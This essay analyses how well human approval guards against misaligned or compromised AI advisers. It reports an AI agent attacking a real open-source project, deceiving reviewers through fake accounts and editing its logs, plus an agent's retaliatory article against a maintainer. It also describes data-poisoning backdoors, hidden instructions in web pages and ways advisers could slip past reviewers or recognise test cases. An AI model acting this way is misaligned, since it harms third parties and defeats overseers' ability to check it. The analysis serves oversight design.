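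Later tests suggest that better wording would not be enough. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. Mythos 5 frequently went ahead with the attack even when it stated, on being asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. It also frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. The researchers then edited the summary of events the model was working from to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. This did not reduce the rate of attacks, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026).

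In a separate analysis, Anthropic restarted models from one point in the original record. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. The situation therefore did not force an attack, since the other models usually did not begin one. The 83% applies only to an agent that has already reached that point and does not measure how often a new run would get there.

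### Why the refusal worked

The code was open to inspection, so the maintainer did not have to rely on the agent's account of the change. But the first person known to have inspected it was a bystander, whom Reuters (2026) identified as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to improve his CV. He noticed the malicious code and posted a warning.

Two accounts, both run by the agent, replied to Demir with detailed explanations of why he was wrong. He told Reuters that the replies made him doubt his conclusion. He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude to help evaluate it, and stood by his warning. The maintainer then closed the request for security reasons. Reuters could not reach the maintainer for comment, so it is unclear whether they would have found the code without Demir.

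Maintainers could check the agent's claims about the code against the code itself, which was on the same page. In disclosure theory, an adviser's claims cannot mislead a decision-maker who can demand proof, and here the proof was already public. Indirect evidence was easier to fake. Gooding notes that maintainers often judge a proposal by the contributor's history and what other users think of it, and the agent could fabricate both.

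The maintainer had other advantages. Refusing had almost no consequences, since the program could go on working without the fix, and there was no deadline. The agent also did not control what information reached the maintainer, because any member of the public could comment. The duty manager at the electricity network has none of these advantages, and the public cannot read her alarm logs.

Demir got a second opinion from Claude, which was made by the same company as the agent's model. Copies of one model may share a flaw, but Claude had no task that depended on getting the change accepted. It gave the right answer, though this was only one conversation. The agent had hidden instructions for such assistants, and an assistant that followed them could have endangered the reviewer. Even careful checking carried some risk. Gooding reports that when the code ran in the isolated environment, the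 agent briefly gained control inside it but got no further.

Gooding describes an incident in a different test, an evaluation by Anthropic, in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library where nobody had to approve it first. Fifteen real systems ran the package before the library removed it. The two incidents differ too much to serve as an experiment, but the comparison suggests that a person who can read the code stops some attacks that automatic systems let through. AISI was less reassured, and wrote that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow".

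### Successes that nobody reports

A single refusal is weak evidence of how often such attempts succeed. An agent that won approval 19 times out of 20 would still fail once, and that failure might be the only case to become public.

Public case reports can understate how often AI agents win approval by deceit, because a failed attempt usually leaves behind someone who noticed something, while a successful one looks like an ordinary approval. Suppose agents make 100 attempts and succeed in 60. If half of the failures become known but only one in 20 of the successes does, the public record would contain 20 failures and 3 successes, which implies a success rate of 13% instead of 60%. The record can also overstate the success rate, because a success that causes a blackout makes the news while a refused request rarely does.

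AISI might have missed its own incident, since nobody was watching the agents as they worked. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and AISI discovered it on 28 July only because general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test machine. AISI has since scanned around 40,000 records of earlier evaluations for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026). Anthropic scanned its own records after four incidents in other cybersecurity evaluations and found no further cases as serious.

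Such searches are the best available remedy because they examine everything the agents did and don't depend on a victim's complaint. But they cover only organisations that keep complete records and search them. AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, but an agent someone runs on a private computer leaves no record that others can search.

### Punishing a refusal

In economists' models of persuasion, the adviser usually cannot reward or punish the decision-maker. A case from February 2026 shows how an AI agent might punish one. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a widely used charting program, closed a change proposed by an account called MJ Rathbun. The account appeared to belong to an AI agent, and the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. The account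 then published an article attacking Shambaugh by name.

The published account is Shambaugh's own. Mason (2026) quotes his first post, in which he says that the closure was routine and that the article was an attempt to damage his reputation. The article accused him of "gatekeeping" and of rejecting the code because its author was an AI, not because it was bad. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* reports that the agent later apologised.

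Shambaugh can confirm that he closed the request and that the attack followed, but he can't confirm that an AI decided on the attack by itself. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* calls the account an "alleged" AI agent and notes that people had recently posed as AI agents on another site. A person may have told this agent to retaliate.

The attack did not get the code accepted, but it could have a greater effect on later decisions, because a maintainer who expects a public attack after every refusal has a reason to accept doubtful changes. An official might face similar pressure if her AI adviser could complain about her to her superiors, or simply recorded each rejected recommendation in a report they read.

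The technology news site Ars Technica published a story about the dispute that attributed to Shambaugh words he had never written. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guessed that the writers had asked a chatbot for quotations and that it had invented them because his site blocked AI systems from reading it. Ars Technica admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations. The story had passed through an editorial process run by people, but Shambaugh recognised the error at once because he knew what he had written.

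### Operators who saw normal readings

An attacker who can alter what an adviser reports can influence the people who rely on it without having to argue with them. The best-known example predates AI advisers. Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Ralph Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems, explained in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) that one version recorded normal sensor readings and played them back to the control room while it interfered with the equipment.

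The operators had full authority to stop the machines and good reason to do so, but their screens showed nothing wrong. The duty manager's rule of weighing the likely damage against the harm a blackout would cause has the same weakness. If false readings convince her that the chance of an intruder is close to zero, she will follow her rule correctly and wait, however great the damage would be.

The malware could not hide that centrifuges were breaking. Staff had to replace them, and international inspectors could see machines leaving the halls. This evidence showed that something was wrong but not what had caused it, and engineers could blame poor parts or mistakes. A security company in Belarus discovered the malware when it examined a customer's malfunctioning computers.

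Stuxnet shows that attackers can hide what is happening inside a plant from the people in charge of it. Experts widely attribute the operation to the United States and Israel. It was costly and targeted one site, so it is a poor guide to how often ordinary attackers could do the same. An AI adviser could make this kind of deception easier or harder. If it read only the control-room data, it would have repeated the false readings and added an explanation. If it also had the maintenance records, it might have pointed out that so many breakdowns were inconsistent with normal readings.

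### Courts that trusted a computer

Britain's Post Office scandal arose from a faulty accounting system, with no attacker involved. From 1999, Post Office branches used Horizon, a system built by the technology company Fujitsu. Horizon sometimes showed shortfalls that did not exist. Over some 15 years, courts convicted more than 900 people who ran or worked in branches of offences such as theft and false accounting, in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

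Judges and juries held all the formal authority. They also had time, lawyers and an opposing side whose job was to dispute the evidence, which are most of the protections that a duty manager lacks. These protections failed largely because the defendants could not examine the system. Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held the records that could have supplied this evidence. Branch managers who said the figures were wrong could therefore seldom show why.

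The High Court found in 2019 that the Post Office's Horizon software had contained bugs capable of causing false shortfalls. More than 500 claimants had together obtained technical evidence that none could have got alone. In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions and criticised the Post Office for failing to disclose what it knew about Horizon's problems. Both the software's faults and the Post Office's failure to disclose them had therefore kept the truth from the courts. The case is evidence of how institutions treat computer records, not of what an AI with hidden aims could achieve.

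Hundreds of similar complaints should have revealed a pattern in the Post Office cases, but each court saw only one defendant, and the Post Office told many defendants that nobody else was having trouble. An organisation whose officials each consult an AI adviser separately could miss a recurring fault in the same way, unless someone collects the officials' doubts in one place.

### Tampering with AI advisers

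Companies have already tried to bias AI assistants in their favour. In *Manipulating AI memory for profit* (2026), Microsoft's security researchers described buttons on web pages that offer an AI summary of the page. Some of the buttons passed the user's assistant a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Over 60 days, Microsoft found more than 50 such instructions from 31 companies in 14 industries.

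These were ordinary businesses looking for customers. If an instruction takes effect, the assistant may favour the company weeks later, in a conversation about something else, when the user has forgotten the button. Microsoft gives the invented example of a finance chief who asks an assistant to compare suppliers and commits millions on its advice. The count covers only attempts, so it does not show how often assistants followed the instructions or whether this changed what anyone bought. A buyer who asked a second assistant that had never seen the page would have a reasonable chance of noticing the bias.

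A second assistant helps less if the tampering happened before the developer released the model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of several sizes on text that included malicious documents. About 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden response to a trigger phrase, even though the largest model learned from more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. Attackers might therefore not need to control a fixed share of the training text, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. But the hidden response was only gibberish, which any user would notice. The experiment leaves open whether so few documents could plant a subtle preference for one supplier or policy, and whether that preference would survive further training by the developer.

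Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, replaced 0.001% of the training text with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to give harmful medical answers, yet they scored as well as untampered models on the standard tests. A hospital that relied on those tests would have no reason to reject a poisoned model, and its doctors would start out trusting it.

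Alber and colleagues also built a check that compares a model's statements with a database of established medical relationships, and it caught about 92% of the harmful content. The check works because the database does not come from the model. It can test a claim that a drug treats a disease, but no similar database exists for checking whether a particular failed login at a substation was an intrusion attempt or a technician's mistake.

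## What reserving decisions for people still prevents

A hospital that checks its AI's statements against an outside database does so voluntarily. The law could require this, but legal rules on automation usually place duties on whoever makes the decision, and an AI adviser doesn't make decisions. Some European rules now also cover advice, though with large gaps. Outside those rules, people are protected only by having the final decision, and how much this protects them varies greatly depending on whether the decision involves a payment, a blackout or a missile launch.

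### Article 14 and automation bias

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including those that advise people. The European Commission's *Article 14* (version of July 2026) gives the Act's rule on human oversight. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names and links in particular to systems that inform or recommend while people decide.

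However, it only requires the provider to make awareness of automation bias possible, and being aware of a bias does not remove it. Wrong advice lowered the scores of the physicians in Pakistan even though they had trained in evaluating AI output. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer recognises the bias. An inspector can confirm that the electricity company warned its managers about automation bias, but the warning is not evidence that they would catch a wrong recommendation.

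Article 14 requires a second person only when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. At least two competent people must then separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum authorities.

The duty manager's adviser may fall outside Article 14. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes critical infrastructure, but for electricity supply it covers only "safety components". The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, explains in its preamble that a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property, but not if the provider intends it solely to assist users or improve performance. An adviser sold to prevent damage from intrusions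 would therefore probably come under the rules, while a tool sold to summarise alarms might not, even if managers rely on the summaries just as heavily.

The EU has also delayed its rules for high-risk systems. Those for the listed uses, which include infrastructure, were due in August 2026, and those for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices in August 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives the dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the products. According to the preamble to the amendments, the reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that systems already in use before the relevant date come under the Act only if their design changes significantly after it, with a separate rule for public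 authorities. An electricity company that installs an AI adviser in early 2027 could therefore use it for years without these duties, unless a later update of the model counts as a significant change.

Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has banned certain manipulative or deceptive techniques, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. An adviser that invented an alarm might fall under the ban. The ban would be much harder to apply to the two substation briefings, which were true but each left out half the facts.

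### When a score counts as the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) went further than Article 14 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. A lender refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

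The credit-scoring company SCHUFA relied on the lender's formal authority in its defence: if only the lender had decided on the loan, SCHUFA had no decision to answer for. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. But the German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was too low. The Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that a narrower reading would let companies get around the rule, because SCHUFA would owe the loan applicant, OQ, no explanation and the lender would not have the information to give her one.

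Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that the ruling was the Court's first interpretation of the GDPR's rule on automated decisions. Some accounts overstate the ruling. Barot (2024), in *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, written for the French data protection authority, says the Court concluded that bank employees never contested the scores and that their involvement was not meaningful. The judgment actually rests on how often a low score led to a refusal. It does not settle how a court would treat a reviewer who examined every file carefully and usually agreed with the score.

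Automated decisions of this kind are unlawful unless the person affected has explicitly consented, a contract makes them necessary or a law permits them. Even then, the person affected must be able to demand human intervention and contest the result. The remedy for relying too heavily on a score is therefore another human decision, which helps OQ only if whoever intervenes has information besides the score. The ruling also concerns the processing of personal data to evaluate individuals, so it would not cover a recommendation to black out a district or bomb a bridge.

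### A promise about nuclear weapons

The AI Act does not cover military systems, and the best-known commitment on AI and nuclear weapons is political. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also called generally for prudence with military AI, but set no limits on using it for early warning, analysis or drawing up the options a president sees.

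The statement protects formal authority, whereas the court in SCHUFA considered who had real authority. Both governments could keep the promise exactly as worded while an AI system supplied everything their leaders knew about an attack. The statement is not a treaty and provides for no inspections. But it does reject a system that launches by itself, the one arrangement in which nobody could refuse to launch.

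### Rules that make a bad system acceptable

Ben Green, an American scholar of government algorithms, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that oversight rules can do harm. He surveyed 41 policies and found that they generally expected people to perform checks that evidence suggests they perform badly. He also argued that promising human review legitimises flawed or controversial systems, because an agency can adopt one and point to the reviewer as the safeguard. Green proposed requiring agencies first to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that the planned oversight works, and then letting the public review and reject the plan.

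His objection depends on what would happen without the rule. If the agency would otherwise have let the algorithm decide alone, even a weak reviewer stops some errors. If it would not have bought the algorithm, the rule may have made its decisions worse, as with the network officer who trusts her adviser and gets 30 decisions in 100 right instead of the 70 she would have got right alone.

The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, lists four conditions for effective oversight in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The conditions, taken from work by Sterz and colleagues, are that the overseer has a means of intervening, the information to evaluate the system's output, the freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role.

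Two of the EDPS's cases show how an organisation can undermine these conditions even when the adviser is not at fault. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three groups. Staff could change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, staff could have stopped false debt notices to welfare recipients, but management rewarded volume over accuracy. A better algorithm would have reduced the errors in both cases but would not have made the reviewers any freer to object.

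The EDPS advises organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations to treat it as if it operated by itself. This is practical advice, not a legal interpretation. When the adviser is misaligned or compromised, information is the hardest of the four conditions to meet, because the adviser supplies much of that information.

### A person who can refuse

Even if none of these rules applies and the adviser is misaligned or compromised, a person can still refuse to carry out any harmful action it recommends. An AI that controls the circuit breakers can black out a district with one command, while an adviser must also get the manager to agree. The agent that tried to plant malicious code in an open-source program failed because the maintainer refused.

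The restriction has to be built into the equipment as well as written into the rules. That agent also tried to steal login details that would have let it accept its own change. If an adviser reads the staff's messages and one contains a password, the adviser may be able to operate the breakers without asking.

The power to refuse protects people only from harmful actions. The adviser can withhold a warning without anyone's approval, so the company also needs alarms that bypass the adviser and reach the manager directly.

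### Twenty attempts or one

An adviser that keeps making harmful recommendations also risks exposure. If reviewers catch each one with chance d, independently of the others, then n of them all pass unnoticed with chance

(1 − d)^n.

| Harmful recommendations | Chance that all pass if d = 10% | Chance that all pass if d = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 98% |
| 5 | 59% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 67% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 13% |

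Even poor reviewers are useful against an adviser that has to succeed many times. Reviewers who catch 10% of harmful recommendations let an average of nine through before the first catch, and those who catch 2% let through an average of 49.

A manager who catches a bad recommendation may take it for an honest mistake. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiment could hardly tell an adviser that made mistakes from one instructed to mislead them. If managers catch 10% of harmful recommendations and report one in five of those, each harmful recommendation has only a 2% chance of leading to an investigation, and the adviser has a 67% chance of making 20 of them without triggering one. The company could lower that chance to 12% by having managers report every rejection and asking one person to look for a pattern, even if managers still caught only 10% of harmful recommendations.

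The formula also assumes that every recommendation gives reviewers a fresh chance to notice a problem, which is untrue if the reviews all rely on the same false data. Suppose an attacker forges the network's sensor readings, and there is a 90% chance that no reviewer can detect the forgery and a 10% chance that it is obvious to any reviewer. Each harmful recommendation still has a 10% chance of being caught, but the chance that 20 pass unnoticed is 90% instead of 12%. Adding reviewers does not help. Three independent reviewers who each catch 10% of harmful recommendations would together catch 27%, but three who read the same forged readings would still catch only 10%. The operators at Natanz were in this position when Stuxnet played them recordings of normal readings.

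A single irreversible decision gives reviewers at most one chance to catch a harmful recommendation. Even if they catch half of all such recommendations, the adviser succeeds half the time, and reviewers who discover the truth the next day cannot reverse the decision.

The risk of exposure can also deter an adviser, or an attacker behind it, that plans ahead. Let G be the gain from a harmful recommendation that succeeds and L the loss from exposure. The attempt is worth making only if

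(1 − d) × G > d × L.

If the chance of detection, d, is 10%, the threat of exposure deters an adviser only if the loss from exposure, L, is more than nine times the gain from success. An adviser that could achieve its whole aim through one decision would not need its position afterwards, so L may be close to zero. Deterrence will not affect a flawed system that does not plan, but such a system also will not time its errors, so they are more likely to occur in ordinary decisions, where somebody can find them.

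### Slower decisions and requests that nobody grants

A person can consider only a limited number of recommendations in a day, which limits how fast harm can build up. Software with authority over an account could send 10,000 false payments in a minute. An official who examines 30 payments an hour can approve at most 240 in an eight-hour day, and during that day a supplier may complain or the bank may ask a question.

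This protection disappears if the official can approve a batch of 5,000 payments with one click. It also weakens as review becomes faster. The targeting officer spoke of 80 approvals an hour with Maven instead of 30. If he caught the same share of errors at both speeds, he would approve wrong targets more than two and a half times as fast. Delay helps only if waiting is safe and somebody uses the time to check.

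Officials would refuse some requests no matter how well an adviser argued for them. A finance director will not transfer the whole pension fund to an unknown account, and a president will not order a nuclear strike on an ally in peacetime. A misaligned system whose aims required such a step could not get officials to take it by asking openly.

However, an official can refuse a harmful request only if they recognise it as harmful. An adviser can split a large theft into 500 payments that each look like an ordinary invoice, or report an ally's aircraft as an enemy's. Each request then resembles ones that officials approve every day. Rules that don't depend on the adviser's description can block some of these requests. A weekly limit on total payments to new suppliers would stop most of the 500 payments, even if every invoice looked ordinary, although it would also delay honest payments in a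 busy week.

### Records, responsibility and replacement

When a person has to approve a decision, the organisation can record who approved it, when and on what grounds. The record cannot prevent the first harm, but it can help investigators find the cause before the harm is repeated many times. They need to see what the adviser showed the manager as well as what she decided. If the log contains only the word "approved", they cannot tell from it that three of six facts were missing. The adviser must not be able to change the log, since the agent in the open-source case edited its earlier activity. No one with a reason to hide the log, as the Post Office had, must have sole control of it.

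Responsibility gives the decision-maker a reason to check the algorithm's advice. Barot warns that this incentive can reverse if the organisation holds the algorithm responsible for the decisions it recommends, because people are then blamed for the outcome only when they depart from its advice. The EDPS warns of the opposite mistake, blaming an individual for failures that began elsewhere. It compares this with attributing an accident to "pilot error" and overlooking poor training or a badly designed cockpit. A duty manager who expects blame for every bad outcome may follow the adviser because that is the easiest choice to defend afterwards.

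An organisation can also replace an adviser it no longer trusts. Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control at one level and keep it at a higher one. The manager may have lost control over tonight's blackout while the company still controls which adviser she uses next month. An AI that ran the network could use that power to make itself hard to remove. An adviser with no such access can only argue to keep its place, although it could do so quite effectively if the company asked it to compare rival products.

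Replacing an adviser works only if suspicions about it reach someone who can act on them. FedScoop's *Just having a ‘human in the loop’ is not AI governance* argues that, before using a system, agencies should name officials with the power to suspend it. Staff must also be able to work without the adviser in the meantime, which is harder if their skills have declined, as the Polish doctors' may have. Finally, the new adviser must not have the same fault. A newer version of the same model might have it, as might any model that reads the same falsified data.

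### A launch, a blackout and a stream of payments

These effects protect people to very different degrees, depending on the decision.

| | Nuclear launch | Grid shutdown | Routine payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Minutes, if missiles seem to be on their way | Minutes to hours | Hours to days |
| Volume | Perhaps one decision ever | A few a year | Thousands a day |
| Reversibility | None | Power can return within hours, but some harm is permanent | Often good, if someone notices soon |
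| Independent information | Several kinds of sensor, which few people can consult | Crews on site, separate meters, the telephone | Contracts, deliveries, suppliers, bank records |
| Result of a wrong refusal | Possible loss of weapons or command centres | Damage may spread | A late payment |

Human approval protects routine payments best. An adviser that slipped in 200 false payments, each with a 2% chance of discovery, would have less than a 2% chance of escaping notice. If each payment were worth £5,000, the adviser would divert about £245,000 on average before one was caught. That is a serious loss, but the company can survive it and may recover part of the money. The estimate assumes that whoever catches the first false payment has the others examined, and that the accounts department can see contracts and delivery notes that did not come from the adviser.

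The grid shutdown decision is harder to protect. The adviser may need only one or two successes, so the risk of exposure does little to deter it, and the manager cannot avoid harm simply by refusing. Her main advantage is that the crew at the substation can look at the equipment and tell her what they see. That helps only if she has time to call and the attacker doesn't control the system carrying the call.

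Leaders deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons have the least time and no second chance. They are strongly reluctant to launch, so an adviser would need to convince them that an attack was under way. Warning systems have produced false evidence of an attack, as in November 1979, when American computers displayed a large Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had entered the live system. Officers checked with the radar and satellite warning stations, which had detected nothing.

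The officers could rule out an attack because the stations' data had not passed through the faulty computers. If one AI system combined all the sensor data before any officer saw them, a fault in that system could leave officers with no conflicting data to reveal the error. The US–China statement would permit this arrangement because a human would still decide. Waiting is less dangerous for a country whose submarines could retaliate after an attack, so a country's choice of weapons affects how much its president can gain from being able to refuse.

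### What restores protection, and what it costs

Organisations can strengthen the human decision by adding separate sources of information, second approvers, delays or direct inspection. Each of these also blocks or slows some good advice, and this drawback is greatest when the adviser is honest and usually right.

A separate source of data protects against false data that all the reviewers share, which adding more reviewers cannot do. The electricity company could install a meter that reports to the control room on its own line, and require a confirming reading from it before anyone orders a blackout over an intrusion. The attacker would then have to falsify data from two systems. But if the meter fails to register one real intrusion in ten, the rule will also block one in ten of the adviser's correct warnings. The company could recover those warnings by letting the manager override the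 rule when the meter registers nothing, but the adviser could then argue for an override.

A second approver is easier to arrange. The EDPS describes two versions of this "four-eyes principle": a colleague reviews the first person's decision, or both judge the case at the same time without knowing each other's answer. Judging separately prevents one person's mistake from influencing the other, but both may still have read the same persuasive report. It would be better to give one of them the underlying evidence without the recommendation.

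The benefit depends on how well reviewers tell good advice from bad. Suppose an adviser is right 95% of the time, and two people judge its recommendations independently, with either able to block one. Suppose also that each person rejects 20% of wrong recommendations and 7% of right ones, roughly as participants did in Shaw and Nave's first experiment.

| Out of 100 recommendations | Bad ones blocked (of 5) | Good ones blocked (of 95) |
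|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 1.0 | 6.7 |
| Two reviewers | 1.8 | 12.8 |

The second reviewer stops 0.8 more bad recommendations and loses about six more good ones. Adding that reviewer is worthwhile only if approving a bad recommendation does roughly eight times as much harm as losing a good one, before counting the reviewer's salary. A strike on the wrong building easily meets that standard, but a small payment to the wrong supplier probably does not.

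A delay gives other evidence time to arrive. Suppose the duty manager could settle whether there is an intruder by calling the crew, which takes five minutes. Let p be the chance of an intruder, C the cost of a blackout and X the extra damage an intruder would do in those five minutes. Calling before deciding is better than ordering the blackout at once if

p × X < (1 − p) × C.

If p is 5%, as in the network's full records, she should call unless five minutes of intrusion would do more than 19 times the harm of a blackout. But if a slanted briefing has convinced her that p is 80%, the call seems worthwhile only if those five minutes would do less than a quarter of the harm of a blackout. An adviser that exaggerates the danger therefore also makes checking look too risky, so the company should set the delay in advance rather than leave it to the manager's judgement on the night. The delay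 will allow some harm whenever an intruder is real, and for some attacks five minutes may be too long.

Direct inspection, such as sending an engineer to the substation or telephoning a supplier, is the most reliable addition because it does not depend on the adviser's account. It is also slow and expensive, so an organisation with thousands of decisions can inspect only a sample. The EDPS warns that inspectors who sample past decisions find harm after it has happened, and that people whose cases fall outside the sample may get no help. It recommends examining more cases where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. An adviser that may be misaligned must not supply that confidence rating, because it could use the rating to steer inspectors away from its harmful recommendations. Choosing some cases at random would mean that any recommendation could be inspected.

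Inspection also requires people who can still read raw logs or judge an invoice without help. To keep those skills, they need days when they practise without the AI adviser, and the organisation has to accept somewhat slower work on those days.

Airports use software to keep screeners alert when real threats are rare. According to the EDPS, it inserts images of fictional weapons into X-ray pictures of luggage at unpredictable moments and tells screeners at once whether they noticed. An electricity company could do the same with false recommendations, withdrawing each one before anybody acted on it. The results would provide an estimate of d, the number missing from the exposure calculation. If managers caught 10 of 100 planted errors, d for errors of that kind would probably be between 5% and 18%, and the chance that 20 harmful recommendations all pass would be between about 2% and 36%.

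Planted errors could also make managers too suspicious. Barot describes research by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to choose human forecasts instead, even though these had up to twice the error rate. The company would therefore have to tell managers how often the real adviser is right, and count the good recommendations they reject as well as the planted errors they catch. It should also keep the adviser and its supplier from writing the test cases, because an adviser that recognised them could behave well whenever one appeared.
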